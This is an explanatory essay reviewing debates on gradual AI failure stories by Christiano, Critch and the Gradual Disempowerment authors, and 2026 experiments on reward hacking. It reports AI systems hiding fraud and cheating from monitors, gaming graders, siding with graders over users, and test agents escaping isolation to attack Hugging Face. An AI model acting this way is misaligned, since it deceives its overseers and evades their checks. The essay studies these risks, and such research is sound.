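Another reader suggested that countries could use AI negotiators to broker a halt in development and AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano saw nothing infeasible about this and thought it "may be the easiest way to avoid this failure". In the story, people know from their own AI forecasts that stopping alone would be disastrous, and they already have treaties that seem to work. Christiano doesn't explain why they never negotiate a treaty to stop together.

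### What protects people from persuasion

Wei Dai asked what keeps people in the story from "going collectively insane" as countries, parties and individuals aim AI-written propaganda at one another. Christiano replied that people's AI systems are still aligned enough to protect them, so most people never see the propaganda. He suggested that people would ignore messages from strangers, much as they already do. AI systems would read other messages first and warn of their intended effect, and senders would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm. People who were easy to manipulate would lose their influence for a time, though governments that cared about their welfare might later help them regain it.

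Christiano's main argument was that manipulation and defence need about the same skill. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable AI on that person's side can predict it too. Dai thought this would fail for philosophy and morality, where nobody has a reliable way to recognise a mistake. An attacker could hold a seemingly normal conversation about ethics while choosing every sentence to lead the listener to one conclusion.

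Christiano considered an attacker that drafts several natural replies each time and sends the most persuasive. With ten drafts, each message would be something a sincere person might write, but five in a row from the most persuasive tenth would happen by chance only once in 100,000. A defender might notice the pattern, but it sees only the messages that arrive, so it may not be able to tell whether somebody is choosing them or the honest arguments favour their conclusion. Christiano accepted this limit for questions where people have to rely on one another's judgement.

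He mostly avoided Dai's problem by postponing it. The story covers little calendar time, and he wanted people to leave the hard moral questions until after the singularity. He still worried that people would go on arguing online and tell their AI not to shield them. His description of the defences is much more specific than anything in the story. He thought the problem might be "too hard for civilization to cope with", even though it didn't seem especially hard in principle. A society that failed at it might never reach the point in the story where the cameras are seized.

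### What happened to the alignment research

Dai also asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example through debate, in which AI systems criticise one another's answers in front of a human judge. Christiano thought they do try such methods, but that it wasn't clear any would change the outcome. Dai replied that a few words about what went wrong would help. Christiano answered that the machines in the story had been trained with such methods, or more likely with better ones invented by then.

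Readers learn that the research took place, but not why it failed. Debate could fail because the judge can't follow the arguments, because both sides gain by hiding the same fact, or because the method costs too much to use on every system. A larger research budget might solve the last problem, but it wouldn't do much to help the judge follow the arguments.

Another reader wondered whether people could keep up for longer by enhancing their own intelligence or uploading their minds to computers. Christiano thought this would delay the catastrophe and speed up the search for a way out, but he expected the delay to be short. If it were 2035, with catastrophe due in 2040 and the singularity in 2045, nobody could put off the catastrophe by many calendar years. The automated economy would give people better technology in the extra time, but human institutions would have little chance to catch up.

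### Critch's Production Web

A week before Christiano's story appeared, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with contributions from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. Its main story, the "Production Web", begins with technology companies selling software that can do a manager's job, including resolving conflicts among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it, and some even automate their chief executives. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another in materials, construction and energy. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

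Goods become extremely cheap. Banks are too slow for the new firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for regulators to follow. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. Courts can't help much either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until nobody can survive.

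Critch then changes who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the rest relax theirs. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if different people lead at different times and some wander off and have to catch up.

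According to Critch, you can say that many agents destroyed humanity together, with none mainly responsible, or that competitive pressure pushed people out. Both descriptions are correct, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. But the first suggests giving each machine a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while the second suggests weakening the competitive pressure. Because of this difference, Critch wanted more AI safety researchers to study groups of interacting agents.

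His fastest version contains far more numbers than Christiano's story. On day 1, a company releases free software for building automated organisations. Developers have launched five of these organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60. One of them hires roughly 100,000 carpenters and gives away 10,000 houses a day, which makes it very popular. In the second year, factories start building factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. Even if every factory lasted only one day, a single factory would lead to nearly ten million new ones on the tenth day.

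These figures make the growth easy to picture, but they don't explain why organisations people created to earn money would cover the Earth in factories. Critch writes that the companies' objective is loosely to maximise production, and that their true objectives are opaque products of their training. The slower versions don't explain the expansion either. A later reviewer thought the post was among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe but was unconvinced by its economics, since large companies can survive for a long time without being efficient and customers sometimes rebel.

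### Which machine, and whose shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy read the Production Web as a case of ordinary misalignment, since the management software clearly didn't serve its owners. Christiano agreed and asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned company would make. He expected such a company to automate and trade like the others, but he couldn't see where it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He also asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, an aligned company should work as hard to secure them as other companies work to secure electricity.

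Critch couldn't tell from the April story whether Christiano thought the individual machines were misaligned or only the whole economy, and he asked for statements of the form "machine X is misaligned because of Y".

Christiano answered that every machine is misaligned, because each does things that it could easily recognize its operators don't want. The investment adviser knows that its client will be angry about the Ponzi scheme. The watchdogs alarm or comfort people depending on what those people asked for, whereas an aligned watchdog would explain the danger as well as it could and suggest policies to avoid it. The machines that hack the cameras know that people wanted safety and used the pictures only to check for it.

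This settles who is at fault in the April story and gives a test someone could apply to a real system. Christiano said less about how the machines became misaligned. Developers used a training method unlikely to produce aligned systems, found the results useful, and had no equally useful alternative. He noted that one could just as well blame short-sighted leaders or the lack of a competent world government.

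Critch answered Christiano with a story about an automated chief executive that starts out well aligned. It meets the board regularly and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals are dropping theirs, so the board tells the executive to carry on without meetings. It warns the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never agree to do so.

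That is the most concrete step in the exchange, because it identifies a decision, the people who make it and their reason. It doesn't explain why the executive eventually stops serving the shareholders. Christiano replied that a system which keeps him happy from day to day while "drifting further and further from what I really want" is a typical example of misalignment. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding it up to perfection. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still get 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999 you get practically zero. The comparison works if small errors build up, but an executive that noticed and corrected its errors wouldn't drift this way.

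Another reader gave a simpler example of a company acting against its shareholders. A firm can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another firm they also own shares in. This partly answers Christiano's question, since a machine that faithfully maximised the share price could hurt the shareholders. But this is again outer misalignment, because the machine would have the wrong target.

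Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much restraint would put people at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano argued that looking after people would cost a rich automated economy very little. He estimated that if he saved 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch thought the danger came from imitation. A business culture focused only on efficiency might spread through one country too gradually to alarm its leaders, and a rival country might then copy it to keep up. The two efficient cultures would share a simple goal and cooperate better than the countries around them. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with Chinese competitors, since firms that did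 so would lose out to firms that sold theirs. Critch suggested that two monopolies might lower their prices to each other if both gained, but Christiano's question about sharing methods remained open.

Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. Economic power, and especially the AI industry, was concentrated in a few countries, which had regulated companies and invaded small states over matters far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them about the danger, they would have the motive and the strength to stop it. He concluded that most of the risk would disappear if each system were decently aligned with its own user. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

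Rohin Shah thought the two stories were similar and both plausible. He wrote that each requires a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither would be plausible if people largely fixed one of those problems. Both stories fit his description, since Critch's story about boards depends on machines that drift when nobody is watching, and the machines in Christiano's story get as far as they do because no country will stop alone.

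### A dozen pages for every answer

When Critch asked for more precision about what AI designers want, Christiano replied that he could add detail in at least three directions. He could describe what people hope to get from the machines. For example, a shareholder expects dividends and wants to spend them on a house, news or a security service. She can easily say that she doesn't want anyone to shoot her, but finds it harder to say what it means to feel safe or free from coercion. He could also describe individual systems, such as the one that chooses a particular drone's flight path and the one that decided to deploy it. Or he could explain how developers trained one of those systems, including which sensors supplied the data, over what period, and who judged the results.

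Christiano thought he could easily write a dozen pages on any of these details, so an author has to be "pretty picky" about which to include. He guessed that running a factory or fighting a war would involve thousands of AI systems. Describing the training of a thousand systems at that length would take 12,000 pages, and would still leave out other details, such as what the shareholders wanted.

A few pages on incentives and control would improve both stories more than a longer account of the robots. The puzzle about inspectors is mostly a question about training, so two pages on what earns an inspector its reward, and who decides whether its evidence is good enough, would help more than a full list of the factory's machines. The Production Web needs more about what its owners want and how they can enforce it. Critch could follow one shareholder who asks for a dividend, show which system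 blocks it, and explain why no court or rival director can overrule that system.

### What an exact story can tell you

Detail also makes a story less likely. If Christiano's percentiles for how hard alignment is, how well society copes and how badly things turn out are independent, multiplying them gives the April story a 0.1% to 0.8% chance. Adding a fourth assumption, that the inner alignment problem is surprisingly small, would lower this to 0.01% to 0.16%. These figures cover every story at least as far from his expectations, so the exact sequence of events he describes is less likely still.

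But the assumptions affect one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is this hard and, if it is, a 20% chance that society is this competent. If even a competent society usually fails when alignment is this hard, the chance of such a bad outcome might be 50%, which makes the whole combination 2% likely. If a competent society nearly always succeeds, that chance might be 5%, which makes the combination 0.2% likely. The answer changes tenfold depending on how well a competent society can cope with a hard problem. Multiplying the percentiles can't settle that question, which Christiano wrote the story partly to explore.

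Neighbouring stories matter even more. Christiano told Filan that the expected loss from failing to align AI was 10% to 20%. An expected loss is not a probability, but the worst failure would lose nearly everything, so the figure can be roughly compared with the chance of a single story. If the April story has a 0.1% to 0.8% chance, it accounts for between 1/200 and 1/12 of his total concern. The rest comes from other stories, such as those in which the systems have hidden goals or civilisation falls into disorder much earlier. Proving that the April story could never happen would therefore remove only a small part of the risk, unless the proof also applied to its neighbours.

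A story's low probability matters less when Christiano uses it to find flaws in training methods. His research looks for methods that should work in a very wide range of cases, and it is often easier to think of one story in which a method fails than to predict how it will behave in practice. A story with a 0.5% probability can reveal a real flaw in a method that developers plan to use on thousands of systems. One reviewer of the April story praised Christiano for saying which parts he found unlikely, because readers can easily mistake detail for plausibility.

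The readers' objections differ in how many of these neighbouring stories they affect. A war or a flood of propaganda would change the route to failure without making the world any safer. The question about inspectors applies to more of the stories, because Christiano thought people who could follow events well enough to prevent the seizure could probably also catch systems with hidden goals. Alignment research affects nearly all the stories about misaligned machines, including Critch's, since a cheap method that worked would prevent most of them. Christiano assumes this research fails but explains how in only a sentence or two.

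## Dates, early signs and possible tests

Christiano gives no starting date in either story, so readers can't tell whether the trouble should already be visible. This was one of three objections to Part I that Grue_Slinky sketched in October 2019 and developed that December in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. Grue_Slinky had been unsure whether the objections were sound, and didn't claim any was decisive.

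### Dantzig's diet

One objection comes from history. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best achievable total, such as the lowest cost, within a set of limits. Dantzig worked for the US military and had access to some of the first computers, so he decided to use one to plan his meals. He told his wife to follow its plan, which included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

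Grue_Slinky concluded that people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't solve their problem, and stop using it there, usually before it does much harm. An anonymous researcher quoted in MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) found the comparison persuasive, observing that our most powerful tools already work much better on some problems than on others, yet the values they serve badly don't seem to have lost out massively. The researcher still suspected that gradual failure was a real risk, but thought the post presented "a real challenge to that scenario as it has been described so far".

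One commenter replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, so trying it carried almost no risk. The systems in Part I act on their own, and their mistakes are subtler. Dantzig also knew immediately that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar. A plan slightly short of one vitamin would be a closer parallel to Part I, because he might have followed it for years. His story is good evidence that people correct mistakes they can recognise, but Christiano was worried about mistakes that people can't recognise.

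Another objection was that nothing like Part I seemed to be happening as the 2010s ended, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning. Grue_Slinky asked how capable AI would have to be before anyone should expect to notice. A commenter answered that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that this has no real precedent. The same commenter thought the disputes about biased AI were already a small sign of the problem, because nobody can measure how fair a system is. The example supports Part I in that companies had neglected something hard to measure, but it also counts against it, because people noticed and complained while the systems were still easy to replace.

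The remaining objection was that Christiano had no special reason to divide tasks by how easy they are to measure. Grue_Slinky suggested dividing them by how much data exists. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred figures to learn from, so machine learning might improve the study of individual markets more than the study of whole economies. Deep learning also seemed weak at working out causes, and for any such weakness, somebody could probably write a story in which it leads to disaster.

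The commenter expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses eventually, and thought that doing what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the ability most likely to stay out of reach. The commenter also expected lack of data to matter less as systems learned to teach themselves from unlabelled material. This reply has held up fairly well. Language models learned from ordinary text, without a labelled collection for every task, and AI has since advanced especially far in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. This is what one would expect if ease of measurement matters, though it doesn't show that AI will keep lagging on tasks that are harder to measure.

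### Happening already, or not yet

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and rationality, read Part I in the opposite way to Grue_Slinky. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events: "This seems like what is happening now, and has been for a while." He thought machine learning had made an old problem so much worse that civilisation could hardly get anything that a short-term feedback loop doesn't measure. He wrote that even on LessWrong, it was nearly impossible to persuade people by appealing to concerns that can't be measured. He thought Part II hadn't quite begun, but he pointed to algorithms whose growing influence makes people pay attention to them, which gives them more influence.

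One reply to Grue_Slinky quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a social media algorithm trained to maximise clicks changes its users to make them more predictable, since extremists reliably click on extreme material. Russell concluded that such algorithms had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy". This is not literally true, since the EU and NATO still exist. The same reply noted that Facebook had reportedly changed its system some time before.

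If Part I fits both a world with no visible failure and a world where failure is everywhere, neither observation is evidence for it. The 90% threshold makes this worse, because defenders can tell anyone who sees no sign of trouble to wait. Mowshowitz's evidence has a different weakness, since by his own account the problem was "already quite bad" before machine learning, and a world without AI might have looked much the same. Tobias Baumann had made a related point, calling these problems "perennial issues" that might get better or worse with advanced AI.

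But Christiano mainly claimed that the gap between a measure and the thing it stands for would widen, and researchers could look for that well before AI runs 90% of anything. Suppose 100 hospitals let AI systems manage their appointments in order to cut recorded waiting times, and 100 similar hospitals don't. Recorded waits fall by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. Researchers telephone a random sample of patients and ask how long they really waited. If the waits patients report also fell by 30% and 10%, the records still track real waits. If they fell by 5% and 9%, the gap is 25 percentage points in the hospitals with AI and one point in the others. If the gap came only from the perennial issues Baumann describes, it would be about the same in both groups.

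Christiano expects proxies to work well at first, so a single comparison wouldn't be enough. The researchers would have to repeat it every year or two, and somebody who believes Part I would have to say by when the gap should appear, because otherwise they could always reply that it is too early to see one. The deadline could be a calendar year or a number of years after a measurable event, such as AI first doing half of the office work in some country. Such an event could also give a starting point to Christiano's range of 3 to 30 years for the takeoff, which has none.

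### Are the stories unfalsifiable?

The three founders of the AI company Mechanize make a broader complaint of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The founders think that a theory about how training goes wrong should make predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and that without any it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe in the danger.

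Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that friendly behaviour from an AI is weak evidence about what it wants, because its makers trained it over and over until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that this argument could apply to anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

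Several of their criticisms don't apply to Christiano. They argue that training shapes a neural network much more finely than evolution shaped human beings, so developers mostly get what they train for. Developers also get what they train for in the April 2021 story, but the problem is that they trained for results that look good. They also reject the idea that people will have only one attempt at making a powerful AI safe, because there are many intermediate cases between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. Christiano agrees that AI will go through an intermediate period, and most of the April story takes place in it.

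They even share some of his expectations. They think the most plausible future risks are those that current systems already show, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The adviser's Ponzi scheme is an example of reward hacking.

Their argument about repairs is more of a problem for Christiano. They write that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched what went wrong and patched it. Christiano could say that patching removes only the faults people see. That may be true, but then he would expect the same record of successful repairs in a world heading for disaster as they would expect in a safe one. The comparison with the cookies also counts more against the April story than against most others, because nearly everything in it looks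 fine until the end.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that some failures won't appear until systems are very capable, so logical arguments have to count for something. The reader also said that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy example. Both points are fair, but a logical argument still needs true premises, and Christiano's premises about training apply to systems that exist now.

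A better defence, from a LessWrong discussion, is that a prediction can only test a theory against a rival that predicts something else. People who feared general-purpose AI agents made a prediction that could be tested against the view that nobody would build such agents for decades, but not against the view of optimists who also expected the agents and thought they would turn out fine. Since neither group's forecast of agents can test its view against the other's, both share the job of finding something they disagree about that could be observed before any catastrophe.

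Yudkowsky has also argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps along the way. You can be sure that a boat with a large hole will sink even if you don't know which cabin will flood first. This argument helps a takeover story somewhat, but it doesn't help a gradual one much, because a gradual story is mostly about the steps. Ngo's complaint that Part II didn't constrain his expectations is therefore more damaging than the same complaint would be about a sudden takeover story.

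Christiano expected evidence to arrive early. In an interview summarised by Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he put the expected loss from AI risk at about 10%. He thought his mind was most likely to be changed by evidence from more powerful systems, such as an AI that carried out a treacherous turn without causing a catastrophe. Shah agreed with most of this, and expected warning signs that the machine learning community wouldn't ignore. Both treated their views as testable, and a claim that is hard to check is much less suspicious when it puts the risk at 10% rather than 99%.

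A possible warning sign came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident is relevant to Ngo's question about whether AI systems could cooperate. But the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is closer to the pursuit of a measure in Part I than to the pursuit of power in Part II.

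### What the 2026 experiments tested

Researchers can test one step in a gradual failure story before the rest happens. In the April story, penalties for fraud give the investment adviser a reason to hide it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar argument about modern AI agents and uses it to explain the attack on Hugging Face. An agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases its reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle, and more training may make them better at evading the monitor. Because the paper analyses incentives, it doesn't establish how often real models learn this behaviour.

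*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and no production model came out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

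If 26% more of the telltale features meant 26% more hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and silent hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This is good evidence for the link between penalties and hiding, at least when models are penalised for what they write about their own behaviour. It also supports the optimists, because Google found the problem in a small run and cites it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

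Models can also learn to hide cheating even when nobody has penalised them for mentioning it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models, many of which learned to cheat on their training tasks. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before, one model cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Perhaps honest-sounding reasoning was closer to its earlier writing. Cheating sometimes led to much worse behaviour in other tests, but not consistently.

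Another link is the claim that training for a score produces systems that care about the score. This is difficult to test because a model that aims to help and one that aims for a high grade usually behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two aims using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

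That is close to what Christiano predicted, and the trend over the run is more informative than a single test of a finished model. But the trend comes from one run, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training that might have counteracted it. Siding with a grader in a test is also different from planning years ahead to protect a score, as the machines in the April story do.

Part II also depends on training producing systems that seek influence, and Christiano didn't know how often that would happen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Its mathematics implies that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit had suggested an opposing pressure in the comments on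 *What failure looks like*. Influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the job, so penalising a model for the computation it uses might partly suppress it. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without the penalty.

Critch's story depends more on how systems behave together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which people share a resource. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. This result is mild evidence against Carl Shulman's argument that most of the risk would disappear if each system were decently aligned with its own user. The evidence is only mild because people have had the same trouble with shared fisheries and pastures for centuries, and have sometimes solved it with quotas and laws. An agent that served everyone would also be a single point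 of failure.

### From a training run to a society

None of these experiments shows that people would lose control of a society, because several other things have to happen first. Developers have to miss the fault or release the system anyway. Companies have to give it important work, competition has to keep them from withdrawing it, and the damage has to become permanent. A laboratory can test the early steps in weeks, but elections, lawsuits and bankruptcies take years. People may also change their behaviour in response to the experiment, as Google's engineers can.

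Testing a single step in a gradual failure story can do much more to refute the story than to confirm it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story needs four things to happen: AI systems learn to hide their cheating (50%), companies deploy them widely anyway (40%), competition prevents repairs (50%), and the loss becomes permanent (50%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is 5%. An experiment that raised the first figure to 90% would raise the total only to 9%, while one that lowered it to 5% would cut the total to 0.5%. Refuting one story may still leave similar ones that don't depend on the same step.

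### A forecast as an illustration

In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This result is hard to interpret if a model can hide its cheating, because the models may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. A test can distinguish these explanations only if someone knows about the cheating that ordinary checks miss.

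The following forecast illustrates how to do that for the Ponzi scheme link in the April story. Nobody has registered it, and all the numbers are invented. An independent evaluator obtains a model from each of five leading developers and trains two copies of each to run the finances of simulated companies. Both copies earn reward for the profit they report, but one also loses more than it gained whenever a standard audit finds a fraud. Since the companies are simulated, the evaluator can see every fraud, including those the audit misses.

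The measure is the number of missed frauds per 1,000 companies. The forecast is that by 31 December 2028, in at least three of the five pairs, the penalised copy will commit at least 50% more missed frauds than the other copy. It is refuted if, in at least four pairs, the penalised copy commits no more missed frauds than the other. Any other result is inconclusive. For a single pair, the results might look like this:

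| Copy of the model | Frauds per 1,000 companies | Audit finds | Audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Penalty, result supports the forecast | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Penalty, result counts against it | 15 | 10 | 5 |

In the supporting case, the penalty reduces fraud by 60%, and clients are better off for now. But an owner who saw only the audits would think fraud had fallen by 94%, and nobody could correct most of the remaining fraud. In the opposing case, the penalty has taught the model something much closer to honesty.

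The two sides should write down their probabilities in advance. Suppose someone who finds the April story plausible gives the forecast a 70% chance of coming true, and a sceptic gives it 20%. A reader who began with equal trust in both should then put 78% on the first view if the forecast comes true and 27% if it doesn't. If both sides give it 70%, the result won't favour either view, and they need to find another link to test.

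If the forecast failed, its defenders could also say that the models of 2028 weren't yet clever enough to hide a fraud. To rule this out, the evaluator should first tell a separate copy of each model to commit frauds that the audit will miss, and include only models that succeed at least half the time. If a model can deceive the auditors on request but doesn't learn to do so when deception is rewarded, that would be evidence against Christiano's account of how repairs fail.

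## The 2025 argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025 by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone. A forecast about hidden fraud doesn't test this argument, because it tests whether AI systems deceive the people they work for. A version of the paper called *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared later that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

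*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and an idea needs somebody to believe it. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions lose a strong reason to look after people. The paper argues that this reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

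### Workers, audiences and soldiers

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee to illustrate its argument about the economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas keep a café supplied, mostly for their own benefit, and customers pay with what they earn from their own work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. If AI does nearly all mental work better than people can, they may have no other tasks to move to.

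As in Critch's Production Web, competition pushes companies to hand their decisions to AI. Some effects could arrive before the technology does. If students expect AI to take over a profession within ten years, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need the AI sooner.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "relative disempowerment" for a world where people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

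Culture similarly depends on people. Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroys the communities holding it usually dies with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI systems could keep writing and spreading a movement's sermons after its last member had died. Kulveit and colleagues see a small precedent in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

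States need people to enforce their orders as well as to pay taxes. Even a totalitarian government has to recruit guards, who might refuse to shoot. Automated police and drones could remove that check, and better surveillance could let governments stop a protest before it began.

### The tax example

Some invented numbers can illustrate the argument about taxes. A government raises £100 billion a year in tax, £80 billion from workers and £20 billion from companies. If it spends £10 billion on schools and clinics, people become more productive, and the revenue from workers rises by 15%, or £12 billion. The spending brings in £2 billion more than it costs, so even a minister who doesn't care about children has a reason to approve it.

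AI then takes over nine tenths of the work. Revenue from workers falls to £8 billion, while taxes on AI companies bring in £192 billion. The government has twice as much revenue and could easily afford the schools and clinics, but spending the same £10 billion on them now adds only £1.2 billion to its revenue. Ministers will keep funding them only if they want to or if voters make them.

Voters also have less to bargain with. A strike by a tenth of all workers would have cut government revenue by 8% before the change, but would now cut it by 0.4%.

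The obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them. A minister who wanted to end a protest could threaten to delay the payments. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes this as shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to protect their economic position just as the state was losing its own reasons to do so.

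Other protections may weaken at the same time. Companies that supply £192 billion of the government's £200 billion can threaten to leave if parliament raises their taxes, and they can pay for a campaign against the increase. Citizens may learn about the dispute from AI systems that those companies own. Normally a free press can expose a parliament that serves a few companies, and parliament can break up a media monopoly. Neither check works well if parliament and the press both depend on the same companies.

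The 2025 paper's main evidence for the tax link is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens, but it overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose citizens can't vote out their rulers, so their situation is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example can't show what happens when a state no longer needs them to.

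In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed strongly with the paper but didn't consider the tax link crucial. He alluded to Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. He gave more weight to people's ability to stop working or rebel. If he is right, automated police matter more to the argument than tax revenue.

### Why aligned systems may not be enough

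In Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, a police force lowers reported crime while neglecting safety. In the tax example, by contrast, every figure could be accurate. The finance ministry could ask its AI which spending raises the most revenue, get an honest answer, and close the schools on that basis. The AI would be intent aligned, but the ministry would have less reason to meet citizens' needs. The two accounts overlap, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make institutions better at acting on harmful incentives they already have, such as a tobacco company's interest in misleading the public.

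Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system follows its instructions. This is the main difference from the April 2021 story, in which every machine knowingly does things its operators don't want.

Many alignment researchers answer that aligned AI will either solve this problem or never exist. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit responded that these researchers seem to imagine an AI that represents them personally. He argued that the most capable systems will more likely come from a powerful company or government, and that weaker AI will already have changed that institution's goals. A citizen's own AI would not have the power to reverse a decision such as closing schools, even if it could explain the reasons for it.

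Mowshowitz thought the paper needed one more premise. The economist Tyler Cowen had assumed in his response to it that people would own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expected competition to make owners give up supervising their systems, as the boards do in Critch's story.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

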